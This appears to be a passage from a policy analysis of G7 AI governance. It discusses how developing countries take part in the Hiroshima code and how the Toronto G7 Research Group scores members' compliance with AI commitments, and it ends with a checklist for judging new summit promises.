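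The code also reflects the G7's priorities. Its most detailed passages deal with the dangers of the most advanced models, which very few companies make. Misuse of those models could hurt people anywhere, so poorer countries benefit from careful testing too. But none of the eleven actions requires a developer to offer affordable access or share computing power, which are among developing states' most frequent requests.

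The usual reply is that early alignment saves money and opens markets. A small ministry can borrow definitions and risk lists instead of drafting its own, and a company can use one set of documents for several countries. Participants in a GPAI workshop in Tokyo in May 2025, including experts from South-East Asia and Africa, concluded that governments should make their AI frameworks more consistent in practice to spare companies extra work. The comparison of the Hiroshima code with ASEAN's guide could have this effect.

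The saving is plausible, but the market benefit is smaller than it sounds. Supporting the code does not give a company the right to sell in a G7 country, and a firm that exports AI to the EU still has to comply with the AI Act. Alignment is most useful to a company such as Infosys, whose foreign customers may ask how it manages AI risks, and much less useful to a country that mainly imports AI.

The reply also doesn't address the complaint about who wrote the rules. Lower costs are a reason for countries to share rules, but the savings would be the same if developing states had helped to write them. The G7's best defence of its method is that a larger group could not have finished a code in five months. That justified a small group in 2023, but not excluding Friends when the G7 next revises the text.

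### Signs of real participation

The number of Friends is weak evidence of developing states' influence. Drafting rights would be better evidence. At the next review of the code, the G7 could send Friends a draft, allow several months for comments, and explain publicly which proposals it accepted or rejected. It could also let a developing country co-chair the review. If the final text then contained something that Friends had asked for and G7 members had not, outsiders could see that the consultation had changed the text.

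Financial commitments are easier to check, because a serious offer includes the amount, the payer, the recipients and the date. An offer of computing power also includes the number of hours researchers will get and the type of chips. Travel matters too, because a small ministry may be unable to send anyone to Tokyo. Japan took this into account in 2026 when it combined the Friends Group meeting with its programme for invited officials, but that programme included only seven countries.

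The third thing to look for is reports from companies in developing countries, and the G7 has made little progress on this. Only one of the 25 organisations in the OECD's first reporting round, Infosys, came from a developing country. This is partly because few companies in these countries build advanced models, but many deploy them and could report on that.

The OECD's eligibility rules are another obstacle, because joining the Friends Group does not make a country's companies eligible to report. As of January 2026, companies in Indonesia, the most populous Friend after India and the United States, were ineligible. The G7 could ask the OECD to accept reports from companies in every Friend state. This would cost almost nothing and give governments that endorsed the code a way to involve their own companies in it.

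## Checking whether commitments were kept

Volunteer students and scholars in the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto run the best-known outside check on whether G7 members keep their promises. The group's *G7/8 Compliance Studies* lists reports on every summit since 1996. The group scores the seven governments and the EU but not companies, so its results do not show whether developers follow the Hiroshima code or kept their Seoul commitments.

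### From a summit text to a score

Analysts first split the leaders' text into separate commitments, following the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), also from Toronto. A passage counts if it contains a distinct action or goal, is precise enough to measure, binds the members politically, concerns the future, and commits the members themselves. Analysts rely heavily on the verb to decide. "Will" and "pledge" normally qualify, "welcome" and "note" do not, and "encourage" and "support" depend on the context. One sentence can contain several commitments. In the manual's example, leaders pledge to depend less on imported energy by conserving energy and developing alternative sources. Analysts count two commitments because each method can be measured.

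Summits produce far more commitments than volunteers can assess, so the group picks a sample. The sample should cover the summit's main themes and draw on every document that contains commitments, roughly in proportion to the number in each. After that, the group may favour commitments that members can carry out within a year and for which reliable information is available.

For each commitment in the sample, analysts define the terms and write down what would count as full or partial compliance. They then spend two to five months collecting public evidence of what each member did between one summit and the next. They look first to government press releases, then to material from international organisations and established news outlets.

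Each member receives one of three scores:

- +1 for full or nearly full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress
- −1 for no compliance, or for action against the commitment

If analysts search everywhere they can and find nothing, the member gets −1. The group averages the scores and converts the result to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100, so an average of 0 becomes 50 percent.

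### The report on Kananaskis

The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed what members did between 18 June 2025 and 1 June 2026 to meet 20 of the summit's 148 commitments. It found an average compliance score of +0.61, or 80 percent, lower than the final score for any of the previous four summits.

One of the 20 was a promise to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small and medium-sized firms, including help with access to computing power. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the EU scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0. The average across the eight members was +0.75, which converts to 87.5 percent, published as 88. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) had given the same promise 75 percent, because France and Germany were still at 0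 in December.

The sample contained six commitments on digital subjects, and no member scored −1 on any of them.

| Commitment | Members at +1 | Members at 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing digital divides | 7 | Germany | 94% |
| AI for small firms | 6 | Japan, United States | 88% |
| Investment in quantum technology | 8 | None | 100% |
| Data security against quantum computers | 6 | France, Japan | 88% |
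| Skills for quantum jobs | 6 | Italy, United States | 88% |
| AI in energy systems and supply chains | 6 | Japan, United Kingdom | 88% |

The six results average 91 percent, the figure Kirton published for AI, quantum and digital commitments together on the eve of the leaders' lunch at Evian. Three of the six commitments concern quantum technology, and the two that name AI are both about adopting it. None of the 20 commitments deals with the risks of frontier models.

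The percentages are also easy to misread because partial compliance earns half marks. The final report contains 160 scores (20 commitments for eight members), of which 106 are +1, 45 are 0 and nine are −1. Members therefore complied fully in about two-thirds of cases, even though the overall result is 80 percent.

### AI commitments since 2018

The G7 Research Group's counts show that leaders have dealt with AI unevenly. The table combines Kirton's (2025) list in *G7 AI Governance* with later results.

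| Summit | AI commitments | What the group assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 24 | Retraining programmes | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | 1 | Exploring ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| Virtual summit, 2020 | 0 | | |
| Cornwall, 2021 | 1 | Rallying partners around a human-centred approach to AI | 94% |
| Elmau, 2022 | 0 | | |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 6 | Setting up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% |
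| Apulia, 2024 | 25 | Making AI at work inclusive, and closing digital divides | 94% each |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 47 | AI for small firms, AI in energy, and closing digital divides | 88%, 88% and 94% |
| Evian, 2026 | None on AI in general, 10 on children's online safety | No results yet | |

The Kananaskis figure covers only the leaders' statement on AI. The group's total of 70 for that summit also includes 21 commitments on quantum technology and two from the chair's summary. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 Charlevoix commitments dealt with risks, but only eight of the 47 in the Kananaskis statement recognised any. The change is large, even though Kirton defines risk broadly and counts much of the Charlevoix text on privacy and skills.

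The group has assessed nine of these roughly 100 AI commitments, including two on digital divides that Kirton lists under AI, and the average score is 92 percent. None of the nine required a government to test a frontier model or impose any requirement on developers. The Hiroshima result also needs care because leaders had told their ministers to set up a working group, and once it existed, every member could score +1 regardless of how much of the work Japan had done.

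Scott puts compliance at 74 percent for 22 assessed commitments on information technology, digitalisation, AI and quantum, compared with 78 percent for all subjects. Her sample goes back to 2000, so it includes promises made long before leaders took up AI. The United Kingdom has the highest score, 90 percent, and Italy the lowest, 51. The eight members' scores average about 77 percent, which does not match the overall 74, and both figures are too close to 78 to show that members comply less with digital commitments. The 78 percent also depends on the method. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, calculates it from 800 commitments since 1975, but gets 71 percent when every year counts equally, because the early years had low scores and few assessed commitments.

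Counts of words and commitments measure attention. Scott finds that digital subjects took up 13 percent of the leaders' text in 2023 and 43 percent in 2025, although the 2023 passages were longer (3,927 words against 2,157). She counts 332 digital commitments in the G7's history, 271 of them since 2016. Such totals depend on how finely analysts divide a text. The Charlevoix vision has 12 numbered commitments, which the group counts as 23. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026) give 150 commitments for Kananaskis as a whole in *G7 compliance from Kananaskis to Évian amid shifting priorities*, two more than in their own compliance report.

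### Do easy promises score better?

A government can get a high score by promising little. On the Kananaskis commitments, all eight members got full marks for "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature", which almost any environment ministry does every year. The lowest score, 31 percent, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets, with minimum criteria and an evaluation of market effects.

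Kirton tested this objection in a passage he added to the manual in March 2026. He sorted the 20 Kananaskis commitments by their verbs, treating a promise to do more than before as ambitious and a promise to carry on as unambitious. On the interim scores, the 12 ambitious commitments averaged 78 percent and the other eight about 70 percent, a gap of about eight points. He gives the second figure as 35 percent because he halved it as a penalty for low ambition. For the 1996 summit in Lyon, the averages were 78 and 60 percent, with no such adjustment.

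These results do not support the idea that modest wording leads to higher scores. But they are weak evidence about difficulty, because a promise's verb is a poor guide to how hard it is to keep. "Promote" counts as ambitious on Kirton's list, even when a government can promote something with a small grant. "Sustain" counts as unambitious, so by this test the promise to small firms required no more than members were already doing. Juricevic (2000), in *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, also classed "We will continue to" as keeping the status quo.

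### Would it have happened anyway?

Under the manual, analysts do not have to show that the summit caused a government to act. A government can count as complying if it fulfils a commitment by chance, or if it had already done everything required before the summit and did not reverse it afterwards. Money from a multi-year budget announced shortly before the summit may also count, if most of the spending falls in the period being assessed.

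Every G7 government had its own reasons to spend money on AI, so some of that spending might have happened without the G7. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a page from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), says that members shared "existing and planned" investments that fit the Kananaskis promises. Canada's entry includes 174 million dollars over three years for programmes to help firms adopt AI. An existing programme helps small firms as much as a new one, but listing it is not evidence that the G7 changed anything.

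A better test would compare what a member planned the day before the summit with what it did afterwards, and look for documents that link the two. This method, which researchers call process tracing, takes far longer than collecting press releases, which is probably why volunteers do not attempt it for 20 commitments and eight members.

### Who chooses the sample?

The group selects commitments by judgement, and its choices can change the result. The statement on AI contained 32 percent of all the commitments made at Kananaskis, so under the manual's rule on proportions, about six of the 20 selected should have come from it. The analysts took three, on small firms, energy and digital divides, and another three from the much shorter statement on quantum technology.

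At the previous year's summit in Apulia, leaders made commitments closer to frontier safety. They promised to deepen coordination between their AI institutes and to develop a brand for organisations that report on the Hiroshima code. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) instead assessed whether members were making AI at work inclusive and closing digital divides. Each of these commitments scored 94 percent, but the scores do not measure cooperation on testing.

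The Kananaskis sample left out two promises that were easy to check and that members appear to have kept, so the selection does not always make governments look better. Leaders had asked for a work plan on AI and energy before the end of 2025, and ministers produced one in Toronto in October. Leaders had also promised a blueprint to help small firms adopt AI, which ministers presented in the G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) on 9 December.

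A larger gap is that the annual reports cover only commitments from leaders' summits, while digital ministers do most of the G7's detailed work on AI. Nobody regularly scores members on the ministers' declaration of May 2026, which includes a plan to make risk assessments easier to compare.

### Is spending the same as an effect?

The scores measure what governments do. The manual lists these actions in rough order of strength: public statements, staff, money, programmes and laws. It treats their results separately, and the annual scores do not cover them. A government can therefore earn +1 for a well-funded AI programme that few small firms join, or that sells them tools they soon abandon.

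The difference between complying with a promise and achieving its aim could be more serious when the promise concerns safety. If leaders promised to strengthen the testing of frontier models, a member could comply by giving its institute more money and staff. The institute might still lack access to the models it most needed to test, as Britain's did with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

The sources probably push scores upwards too, since ministries announce new programmes more eagerly than delays. The rule that missing evidence earns −1 lowers them, particularly for governments that publish little. The scores can also reflect a change of course, which they would miss if the method rewarded every government for routine activity. The United States' score on the Apulia commitments fell from 95 percent in December 2024 to 75 percent in May 2025, a period in which the Trump administration replaced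 the Biden administration.

### The group's reply

The Global Governance Program accepts much of this criticism in its manual. It acknowledges that the three-point scale involves judgement, that some promises take longer than a year to keep, and that showing a summit caused an action requires detailed process tracing. It describes its sample as systematic but not random, and intended to represent the summit as a whole. Analysts judge members against what they promised, not what would solve the problem. The program adds that breaking a promise may be wise if conditions change, and that summits also produce private understandings and new principles that the scores don't measure.

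This is a good defence of a limited measure. The reports run to hundreds of pages, cite their evidence and invite corrections, so readers can learn a lot from them about whether governments did roughly what they announced. But the group's more public statements go further than its method supports. In December 2025, Kirton cited average compliance of 92 percent on AI, based on four commitments, one of which was to "explore ways" to advance work on AI. He concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits.

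The manual also compares summit promises with election promises. Researchers at Laval University in Quebec found that four newly elected Canadian governments had fulfilled an average of 33 percent of their campaign pledges after one year and 72 percent by the end of their terms. Summit promises look reliable by comparison, but parties usually write campaign pledges for a four-year term, and the two projects score promises differently.

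### What seems to raise compliance

The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels began research on this question with a study of summit promises from 1975 to 1989, and the Toronto group built on their method. Ella Kokotsis's *Keeping international commitments* (1999) then examined why governments complied with environmental and development promises. More recent work focuses on "compliance catalysts", features of a commitment's wording that might make governments more likely to act. They include a numerical target, a deadline, a named organisation to do the work, a task for ministers, and a promise by leaders to review progress at a later summit. *Raising Compliance with G20 Commitments* describes the same approach for the G20.

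The evidence on whether deadlines improve compliance is mixed. Dobson (2026) reports average compliance of 90 percent for development commitments with a one-year deadline. For climate commitments with a deadline of any length, Pirzada (2026) reports 76 percent, slightly below the G7's average for all subjects. Compliance was slightly higher, at 79 percent, for climate commitments that mention the UN climate convention. Scott recommends more meetings of the responsible ministers to improve compliance on digital subjects.

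None of this proves that adding a deadline makes a government act. Leaders may set deadlines mainly for things they already expect to finish, and most of these studies rely on the Toronto group's own scores. Deadlines are still useful because they let outsiders tell when a promise is late. Kirton found that only eight of the 172 commitments made at Evian had a precise deadline, and only one, on cancer, included a promise by leaders to review their own progress.

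### A checklist for a new AI commitment

A reader can judge most new commitments without a scoring manual by asking five questions:

1. **Actor:** who has to do something?
2. **Act:** what exactly must they do?
3. **Date:** by when?
4. **Evidence:** what could an outsider look at to see whether they did it?
5. **Baseline:** what were they already doing before the promise?

The Evian sentence on frontier models is a useful test of whether the G7 keeps its commitments. Leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks arising from artificial intelligence".

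| Question | Answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Finance ministers and central bank governors, with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies | None, the actors are clear |
| Act | "Further discuss" | One item on a meeting's agenda would be enough |
| Date | None | The task can never be late |
| Evidence | No report or other published result | Outsiders depend on what ministers choose to announce |
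| Baseline | Discussions were under way, and the G7's financial cyber experts had published a statement on AI in 2025 | Another discussion would not show that the request changed anything |

The sentence passes on only the first of the five questions. *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), which grades summit texts against goals that analysts set beforehand, gives a B to this passage and a companion sentence on cybersecurity agencies. The goal was stronger international cooperation on assessing and reducing AI risk. The grade is generous, since leaders did not ask anyone to assess a model or reduce a risk.

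Useful work can still follow a weakly worded commitment. Finance ministers have since planned exercises on AI risks that go further than the leaders asked. But the ministers would not have broken a promise if they had only talked.

Leaders were more specific about children's online safety at the same summit. They asked ministers to assess progress on a set of common principles "at the latest by the end of this year", although the request does not require ministers to publish their assessment.

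The frontier AI sentence could have met all five tests with little extra effort. Leaders could have promised that, before the 2027 summit, every member's finance ministry, central bank and cybersecurity agency would take part in a joint exercise on an AI-assisted attack, and that the presidency would publish the main weaknesses found. The baseline would be the cyberattack simulation that the G7's financial experts completed in May 2026. Supervisors would then have to check whether banks had fixed those weaknesses to find out whether the banks had become any safer.
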